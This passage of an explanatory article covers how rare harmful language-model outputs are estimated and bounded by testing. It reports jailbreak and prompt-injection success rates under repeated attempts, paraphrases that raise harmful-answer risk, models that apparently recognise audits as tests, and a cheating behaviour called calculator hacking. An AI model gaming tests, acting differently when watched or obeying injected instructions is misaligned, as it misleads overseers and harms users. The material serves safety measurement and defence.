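With $\bar q$ at 0.1% and $c$ at 1%, the failure probability is 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500.

Liu and colleagues warn that they did not fit $\bar q$ or $c$ to data, and that their arithmetic experiments can't test the recurrence because those experiments retry whole answers without observing individual steps. They present the recurrence as a qualitative approximation that holds only while the predicted probabilities remain below one. In this example, it becomes inaccurate before they reach one. It gives a failure probability of 64% at step 650, but with a 0.1% error rate after correct steps, 52% of runs would still have no errors, so the probability could be at most 48%. The recurrence illustrates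 how a cascade could begin but can't predict the outcome of a long run.

### Measured error rates

Sinha and colleagues measured a cascade of errors directly. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan, a failure could only come from carrying out the steps.

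Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best of the smaller open models, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas LeCun assumed a constant error rate. Changing the sampling temperature did not affect these trends.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Even when the record had no errors, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When the record contained errors, large models became less accurate too, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues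 call this effect self-conditioning and also report it in more realistic tests of agents, including web shopping.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may have avoided the errors by working out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, which supports the second explanation. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

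Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in one answer. At a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Both models are from 2025, and the task is much simpler than real work.

Other evidence suggests that accuracy can fall faster than exponentially. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave five leading models repetitive tasks of increasing length, such as shifting every letter in a string by one place or adding long numbers, without access to a calculator or code. They fitted the share of fully correct answers of length $N$ with

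$$P(\text{correct}) = \exp\left(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}\right)$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary exponential decay with an error rate of $\beta_0$. If $\beta_0$ is 0.1%, for example, an $\alpha$ of 1 gives success rates of 90% at length 100 and 82% at length 200, but raising $\alpha$ to 1.02 lowers these to 49% and almost zero. The data ruled out ordinary exponential decay for all 19 combinations of model and task. Several other curves with a sharp drop fitted about equally well.

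Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but they leave the mechanism open. Errors that cause later errors within the same answer cannot explain the drop, because a fully correct answer contains no errors. Steps that follow only correct ones must therefore become less reliable in longer tasks. Longer strings may make it harder for a model to track its position. Errors in the models' hidden reasoning could also contribute, as could errors elsewhere in the same reply, since each prompt contained ten problems.

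Keeping track in writing can help models avoid errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) compares its results with an earlier experiment involving 196 dependent tool calls. In that experiment, the model tracked the number of rounds only implicitly and lost count, while the explicit written counter in the newer experiment stayed accurate. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. Recovery is possible in some settings and rare in others, so a single value of $r$ will not describe them all.

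### Long tasks

Models now complete tasks far longer than they could if each step had a 1% chance of a fatal error. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps correctly at least 80% of the time, while a model with that error rate would do so about once in three billion attempts.

The evaluation group METR uses a wider range of tasks and measures each task's length by how long people take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's original results showed the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months. In its November update, METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. A model with a constant error rate could make only about seven fatal errors per million tokens if it were to succeed half the time on a task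 that takes 100,000 tokens.

These results contradict the pessimistic numbers but don't settle whether success falls exponentially with length. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is a single point on the curve, and a model with a constant, very small error rate would also have such a point. It would then succeed a quarter of the time at twice that length. Even a full curve would be hard to interpret, because tasks that take people longer are often also more difficult. Success rates on whole tasks also can't distinguish a model that rarely makes errors from one that often recovers from them. An agent that writes software, for example, can run its code, see a test fail and fix the fault, even though its earlier tokens remain in the record.

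Recovery is harder when nothing reveals the mistake. Newsroom America also reports weaker results on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks lack an automatic check, but they differ from software work in other ways too, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from uncorrected errors.

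On accuracy, LeCun's conclusion therefore follows from his premise. If every token carries at least some fixed chance of a fatal error, a long enough answer will almost certainly fail. But no one has shown that such a minimum exists for models in general, and if there is one, it can be low enough to allow thousands of correct steps.

### Harmful text

In his lecture, LeCun applied the same argument to toxicity, claiming that autoregressive models cannot be made non-toxic. But the rate of factual errors is a poor guide to the rate of harmful outputs. A wrong running total is usually harmless, while accurate instructions for making a poison are dangerous because they are accurate. A model could therefore become more capable of harm as it makes fewer errors over long tasks.

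The risk also depends on where in an answer the model can go wrong. In the harmful-request example, most of the danger lies in the first token, where the model either begins a refusal or complies. If the model always continued a refusal it had begun, the risk would stay at about 4% for an answer of any length. Suppose instead that a model starts safely but has a 0.001% chance at each token of drifting into harmful text. The risk is then 0.05% for a 50-token answer and 4.9% for a 5,000-token answer. Testers who used only short answers would find the first problem and almost certainly miss the second. To tell the two apart, they need to record where in an answer harmful text begins. The studies by Sinha and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues measured only wrong answers to harmless tasks.

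Recovery also helps less with harmful text than with factual errors. A model that corrects "Sydney" to "Canberra" has still answered the question, but if it writes a dangerous instruction and then withdraws it, the user may already have read it. LeCun's assumption that an error is permanent is too strict for most tests of accuracy, but it can be nearly true for harmful text that reaches a reader as the model writes it.

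## How rare harmful answers are measured

A reader can act on harmful text as soon as it appears, so testers need to know how often a model will produce it. For a single prompt, the quantity to measure is the query risk, which is the probability that one answer is harmful at fixed decoding settings. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define it in terms of a judge's labels:

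$$p = \Pr_{y \sim \text{model}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[h(x, y) = 1\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer drawn from the model, and $h$ is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

### Repeated draws

If one answer is harmful with probability $p$, it is safe with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent answers are all safe with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

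$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If every compliant opening in the earlier example led to a harmful answer, the query risk would be 4.7%, and ten draws would produce at least one harmful answer 38% of the time.

The expected number of harmful answers, $np$, differs from the chance of getting at least one. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the expected number in a million queries is one, but the chance of at least one is 63%. There are none 37% of the time, and the average is still one because there are two or more 26% of the time. The two quantities are nearly equal only when $np$ is far below 1. Angell and colleagues equate them in a footnote that uses this same example, where they differ by more than a third.

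Even a small risk of a harmful answer matters when a model receives many queries. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If each message had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, ChatGPT would give about 2,500 harmful answers a day.

The formula applies to one prompt with a fresh draw each time, so using an average risk across prompts can mislead. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a query risk of 50% and the rest have none, which makes the average 0.5%. The formula would give a 4.9% chance of harm in ten draws. But someone who picks a prompt at random and asks it ten times has only a 1% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, while someone who knows the risky prompt has a 99.9% chance.

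### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues measured query risk using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. They added no text designed to get past a refusal. Five safety-trained open models answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small model fine-tuned as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted a score of at least 0.75 as harmful.

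| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B did up to about 1,000 samples per request, but it answered more of them harmfully beyond that.

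The second column is a worst-of-k count with $k$ equal to 10,000, so a request counts if any of its 10,000 answers is harmful. Llama's 74.0% therefore includes both requests with about a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer and much riskier ones. The comparison also changes both the decoding rule and the number of answers, so a single answer at temperature 1 would have been a cleaner baseline.

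Judge errors accumulate over repeated samples, as harmful answers do. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe answers to the same request. It could therefore make most requests that produce only safe answers look risky.

The results for Olmo limit how much of the table false alarms can explain. For 82.1% of requests, the judge flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 answers. If the judge's false-alarm rate were the same for every answer, it could be at most about two in 100,000, and false alarms would account for at most 17.9 points of Llama's 74.0%. But the rate may differ between models, because one model's way of refusing can be harder to classify than another's. Borderline answers add further uncertainty. For example, the judge gave a score of 0.75 to a Llama answer that warned that making fake identity documents is illegal,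 then offered general steps "for educational purposes".

### Importance sampling

Measuring the rate of harmful answers requires a large sample when they are rare. The relative error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of harmful answers found. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million answers.

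Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing answers from a second model, called the proposal, that misbehaves more often. It then corrects for the difference by weighting each harmful answer:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(x, y_i)$$

Here $p_{\text{target}}$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the tested model and the proposal give to answer $y_i$. Suppose only one harmful answer is possible, and its probability is 0.01% under the tested model and 20% under the proposal. Its weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 draws the proposal produces it about 100 times, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.01%, which is correct. The standard error is about 9% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million answers for the same precision, and 500 ordinary draws would usually contain no harmful answer.

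In practice, the reduction in sampling is much smaller because harmful answers can be worded in many ways, each with its own weight. Angell and colleagues made less safe versions of each tested model and searched for one that would give stable weights. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, and it helped most where these were rare.

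The method can fail badly if the proposal rarely produces one kind of harmful answer. Suppose the tested model can also give a second harmful answer, with a probability of 0.03%, so the true risk is 0.04%. If the proposal gives this answer a probability of only 0.001%, then 99.5% of runs with 500 draws never contain it. Those runs give an estimate of about 0.01%, a quarter of the true value. In the rare run that does contain it, the answer has a weight of 30, which raises the estimate above 6% and keeps the average over many runs correct.

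Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Shifting a proposal further towards harmful text can make it worse, because the proposal may concentrate on the few harmful answers that are easiest to find. Mixing in draws from the original model keeps the weights from becoming extremely large, but the missed answers remain rare.

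Liu and colleagues estimated how often a very small model that writes children's stories produced a toxic one, then lowered the threshold for "toxic" and reused the same samples. Angell's method was 3% off for the original definition but underestimated the risk by 58% for the broadest one. A developer who revises a harm policy therefore can't safely reuse old reweighted samples.

The lowest estimates are the hardest to verify. Angell and colleagues estimated one of Phi-4's query risks at 5 in a trillion, but they compared their estimates with ordinary sampling only for requests where at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful. An estimate that low could mean that Phi-4 would almost never give a harmful answer, or that the proposal didn't cover the ways it would give one.

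### How much the wording matters

A query risk applies to one exact prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to get past refusals, and estimated the risk of each version. Many of the estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million for a request asking for the "best way" to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for a paraphrase asking how to spread such beliefs "most potently".

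Ordinary sampling confirmed that paraphrasing a request can change the risk of a harmful answer. On 100 requests with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and to 61% of the paraphrases with the highest estimated risk. The shares rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures compare each original with the version estimated to be riskiest out of 25, so a typical paraphrase would raise the risk by less. They still show that a low risk for one wording is poor evidence that another wording is also low-risk.

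Ordinary mistakes can depend on small details of the prompt too. Kim and colleagues tested models on school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers and taking a majority vote over several answers to remove chance errors. In one problem template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was set to 2/7. They then sampled error-prone versions more often and reweighted the results, which reduced the number of answers needed to measure a failure rate by a factor of up to 156. It is unknown whether harmful answers are as concentrated in particular prompts, since a request has no fixed list of numbers to vary.

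### From random prompts to staged sampling

Early work on rare outputs of language models drew the prompts at random and kept the decoding fixed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used greedy decoding, so each prompt either produces a given token or doesn't. They tested methods for estimating how often random prompts would make a tiny model choose a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts to find the correct probabilities, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

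Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. The alternative, fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and extrapolating to the rare token, was less accurate but still beat ordinary sampling. It interested Wu and Hilton because it doesn't require finding a prompt that triggers the behaviour, whereas importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it finds no such prompt.

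Another family of methods reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. *SCARCE* (2026) traces the idea to structural engineering, where it helps to estimate the chance that a structure fails. A score $s$ measures how close a sample is to the event, and thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ divide the way there into stages, with $L_0$ low enough to include everything:

$$P(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

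The method can split an event with a probability of one in a million into six stages that each succeed one time in ten. At each stage, it discards the samples below the threshold and makes new ones from the survivors. With 1,000 samples per stage, it needs roughly 6,000 in total, whereas ordinary sampling would need a million to see the event once on average.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied such stages to the internal activity of the same kind of tiny models. Their method often had the lowest error when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. That tendency can be an advantage in a safety test, where missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

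### Copying promising partial answers

Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble brings a similar idea to the generation of a single answer. It exploits the fact that a model continues from whatever prefix it has:

1. The program starts many answers to one prompt and gives each an equal weight.
2. After a fixed number of tokens, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful.
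3. It gives each group about the same number of places, copying answers in small groups and dropping some from large ones. Each group's total weight stays the same.
4. The original model continues all the answers, and the program regroups them at regular intervals.
5. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers.

Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished answers look like refusals and two look compliant. The program gives each group 50 places. It divides the compliant group's total weight of 0.02 among 50 copies, so each has a weight of 0.0004, while each refusal has a weight of 0.0196. The program can then explore 25 times as many compliant continuations without overestimating how common they are.

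Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the answers, but poor grouping makes the method less efficient. The judge's score is not very informative early in an answer, so they first grouped answers by the model's internal activity and switched to the score later. Because all the text comes from the original model, they could also reuse their samples after widening the definition of toxicity. Their errors were then 1% to 14%, compared with 58% for Angell's method.

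The comparison of the two methods used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 answers per estimate and five runs. The table gives the average estimate and its spread. The last column gives the spread the binomial formula predicts for 1,024 ordinary answers.

| Type of request | Rate in 10,000 ordinary answers | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted Ensemble | Calculated spread, ordinary sampling |
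|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% ± 0.63 | 2.23% ± 0.52 | ± 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% ± 0.72 | 3.19% ± 0.76 | ± 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% ± 0.13 | 0.31% ± 0.07 | ± 0.16 |

Weighted Ensemble came closer to the reference rate each time. But for the two more common kinds of harm, ordinary sampling would have been at least as precise, so neither method was worth using. The advantage over ordinary sampling appears at lower rates, and even then it can be modest. For a toxic story with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version of Weighted Ensemble needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. A version that grouped by the judge's score alone needed more than twice as many.

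Yang and colleagues report much larger gains with importance sampling. They trained a proposal distribution for each of more than 300 events in two small models. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute used for training. These events involved the presence of particular tokens, which a program can check exactly. Harmfulness depends on meaning and has to be assessed by a fallible judge, so the same gain may not carry over.

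Another method repeatedly rewrites finished text. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a finished story at a random point, had a small model write a new ending, and kept or rejected the result by a rule that favours unusual stories. They then corrected for this bias to estimate how often the model writes text that is very hard to read. Each new story resembles the previous one, so the method can miss isolated kinds of rare text. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

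Most of these methods need access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid needing that access by varying the prompt in stages and looking only at the answers. They used as few as 200 evaluations, and the models they tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they measured excessively long or repetitive output rather than harm, and their prompts were artificial strings of tokens. They warn that the results do not estimate how often such output occurs in real use.

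### Forecasting the risk of unseen prompts

A developer also needs to know about prompts that no one has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let $Q(n)$ be the query risk that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\, n^{-\beta}$$

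and fit the constants $C$ and $\beta$ to the ten riskiest prompts in a test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a risk above $10^{-4}$. Making $n$ ten times larger has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the pattern holds, the exponent is 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, which means risks of 0.2% and 1.7%. A test in which every prompt looked safe can therefore predict that a larger set will contain a risky one.

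Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used tests with 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution instead of the extremes.

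They also calculated the chance that at least one of $n$ different prompts produces the harmful text when each gets one answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This chance can be high even if every $p_i$ is low. To save computation, most tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many other ways. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. Its average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

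Better estimates of query risk could replace the fixed sentence, as Angell and colleagues propose. In their own forecast, they let $F(\tau)$ be the share of tested prompts with a risk of at most $\tau$, and put the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ at

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

If 99.9% of prompts have a risk of at most 10%, a set of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including a riskier one. Forecasts based on 30% of the paraphrases fitted the other 70% well. That was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides. The formula also gives zero whenever no tested prompt exceeds $\tau$, which is when a developer most needs the extrapolation by Jones and colleagues.

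Both forecasts assume that new prompts resemble the tested ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made the test prompts more realistic. At OpenAI, they took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. They used the share of bad answers to forecast how often the model would give bad answers after release.

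Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with the rates later observed in use over several releases of GPT-5 models. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It also greatly underestimated a form of cheating called calculator hacking, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the one in which the released model ran.

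Replaying typical conversations gives a realistic average but few examples of rare harm. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 3 in 100,000. On a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate could occur about 75,000 times a day.

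## What testing can guarantee about a model that samples

Many safety tests produce no harmful answers. This result puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate, but the limit is often higher than a reader would expect and holds only under conditions that are hard to meet.

### The zero-failure bound

By the formula for repeated draws, a model that fails with probability $p$ passes $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. One that fails 1% of the time therefore passes 100 trials 37% of the time. To find an upper bound, a tester looks for the failure rate $p_u$ that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

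$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_u = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p_u) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When the rate is small, $\ln(1-p_u)$ is close to $-p_u$, so

$$p_u \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a model failing 1% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
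| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | practically 0 |

Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a small trial has a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) also uses it to plan trials. In one example, a cancer drug causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment with the drug and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless on so little data.

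The 95% confidence level means that if a model's true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. It is not the probability that a particular model's rate is below the bound. The 5% limit no longer holds if a developer keeps testing new versions until one passes. If 20 versions each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one completes 300 trials without a failure is 63%.

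The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. Clean results from 300 answers to one prompt bound the query risk of that prompt, whereas clean results from one answer to each of 300 random prompts bound the average risk over prompts of that kind. Testing a few prompts many times each can mislead. In the earlier case, one prompt in 100 has a query risk of 50% and the rest have none. A tester who draws ten prompts and samples 30 answers to each will miss the risky kind 90% of the time and get 300 clean results. With one answer to each of 300 random prompts, the test would be clean only 22% of the time.

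### What a clean test takes for granted

A failure counts only if the judge notices it. If the judge catches a share $s$ of the harmful answers, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$, so 300 clean trials with a judge that misses half of the harmful answers give an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, similarly recommends checking claims that a drug had no serious side effects by asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

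Judges can also miss more in one model's answers than in another's. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025), a critique of safety evaluations, compared two widely used judge models on almost 5.3 million answers and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. It recommends that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check about 100 of the judge's labels by hand.

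The test prompts also have to resemble those the model will receive in use. According to Beyer and colleagues, the common public test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, most of them short single requests in English. Suppose 10% of real requests come in a form the test left out, such as long conversations. Even if 300 trials without a failure show that the model fails at most 1% of the time on the rest, its overall failure rate could be as high as 11%, because it might fail on every request of the untested kind.

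A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which used tools for reading the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model linked a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 to signs that it took the situation for a test, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the audit results for the effect.

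Finally, the bound covers only the model and settings that the tester used. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six slightly different set-ups. With a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests, depending on details such as the number format and the template around the prompt. Without one, it succeeded on 47%. Anthropic describes the opposite effect in the system card for Opus 5, the report published with the model. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. A test with a system prompt is therefore weak evidence about how the model behaves without one, and vice versa.

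### Attackers who can try again

An attacker violates the bound's most important condition by choosing prompts likely to cause failure. The attacker can also repeat a prompt until the model gives a harmful answer. If a model's failure rate equals the bound from $n$ clean trials, it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next $n$. So 300 clean answers to a prompt can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker succeeds within 300 attempts at that prompt.

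To protect against repeated attempts, a test needs many more trials than the attacker has attempts. Limiting an attacker with $k$ attempts to a 5% chance of success means keeping the risk per attempt below about $0.051/k$, and establishing that takes about $58k$ trials without a failure. For ten attempts at one prompt, the model would have to answer that prompt 584 times without failing.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) measures a prompt's risk by the number of answers someone has to sample before an unsafe one appears, and computes a statistical lower bound on that number. The measure still makes sense when successive answers are not independent, as when an attacker adapts to each reply. An operator could use it to decide which prompts need stronger checks or how many attempts to allow.

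Retries can make a prompt injection attack much more likely to succeed. In such an attack, an outsider puts instructions in material that a model reads for its task, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, about 13 times the single-attempt rate. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would be 38% and 99%. A mixture of easy and hard cases produces lower rates like those measured, because retries add little where an attack nearly always fails.

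The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Later models do much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will meet, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved, because an attacker will look for scenarios the test left out. In Gray Swan's more general test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the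 time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

### Tests that use only greedy decoding

Much research on attacks and defences measures a model's greedy answers, although users mostly receive sampled ones. Beyer and colleagues call greedy decoding the dominant set-up in the field and argue that it makes models look safer than they are. In the earlier example, a greedy test would find only refusals, but 100 answers sampled at temperature 1 would include at least one non-refusal more than 99% of the time.

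Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that drawing many answers to one fixed prompt at temperature 1 can often break leading models' safeguards. Testing with greedy decoding can also exaggerate an attack, because a prompt that works there may fail more often when the model samples. They want researchers to draw several answers under realistic settings and judge each one separately. They also want papers to distinguish attacks that get one attempt from attacks that get many, partly because each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm.

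More draws help only if testers interpret them correctly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compared three answers per prompt with 100, both at temperature zero. The 2026 paper reports that estimates of the failure rate settle after about 20 to 50 answers and suggests that testers can stop there. That is sensible for common failures. For rare ones, 50 clean answers still allow a failure rate of 5.8%, and the estimate looks settled from the start because it is zero every time. The usual formula for the standard error makes this worse:

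$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If the estimated failure rate $\hat p$ is zero, its standard error is also zero, whether $n$ is 3 or 3 million. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for software-engineering systems built on language models, recommends sampling until the result reaches a precision chosen in advance or the budget runs out. For a test with no failures, a tester could set that target with the zero-failure bound, which requires 299 trials without a failure for an upper limit of 1%.

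Reports of attack tests vary in detail. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 breaks down attack success by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, as VentureBeat noted, so readers can see the effect of retries. Beyer and colleagues found that few academic papers on attacks and defences report confidence intervals, which matters because the samples are small. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 58%, and some studies use only 40 or 50 prompts.

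Beyer and colleagues also give reasons for keeping tests small. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model computations per prompt, so larger tests would shut out researchers with small budgets, and machine learning has often progressed despite noisy measurements. These are reasonable arguments for using small tests to compare two methods with very different success rates. They do not support a claim that failures are rare, because the number of trials limits how low a failure rate a tester can establish.

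### What would remain without sampling

If a developer removed both sampling and numerical nondeterminism, every prompt would have exactly one answer. One trial would then be enough to test a given prompt, unless the judge graded the answer wrongly, and an attacker would gain nothing by sending the same prompt again.

But testers would still be unable to try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. The bound of $3/n$ would now apply to the share of prompts that fail, under the same assumptions about the judge and the choice of prompts. An attacker could search for failures by rewording a request instead of resampling the answer. Much of the attack research that Beyer and colleagues review already optimises a prompt and then tests it with greedy decoding.

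Prompt injection would remain too, because its main cause is unrelated to random sampling. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that cause by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older weakness in websites. He warns security specialists against assuming that the same remedy works for both.

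Many websites store their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text into a command, the database may run part of that text as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. This protection comes from the structure of the program, so it works on every run, even for inputs nobody has tested, and programmers don't have to infer it from a long series of successful tests.

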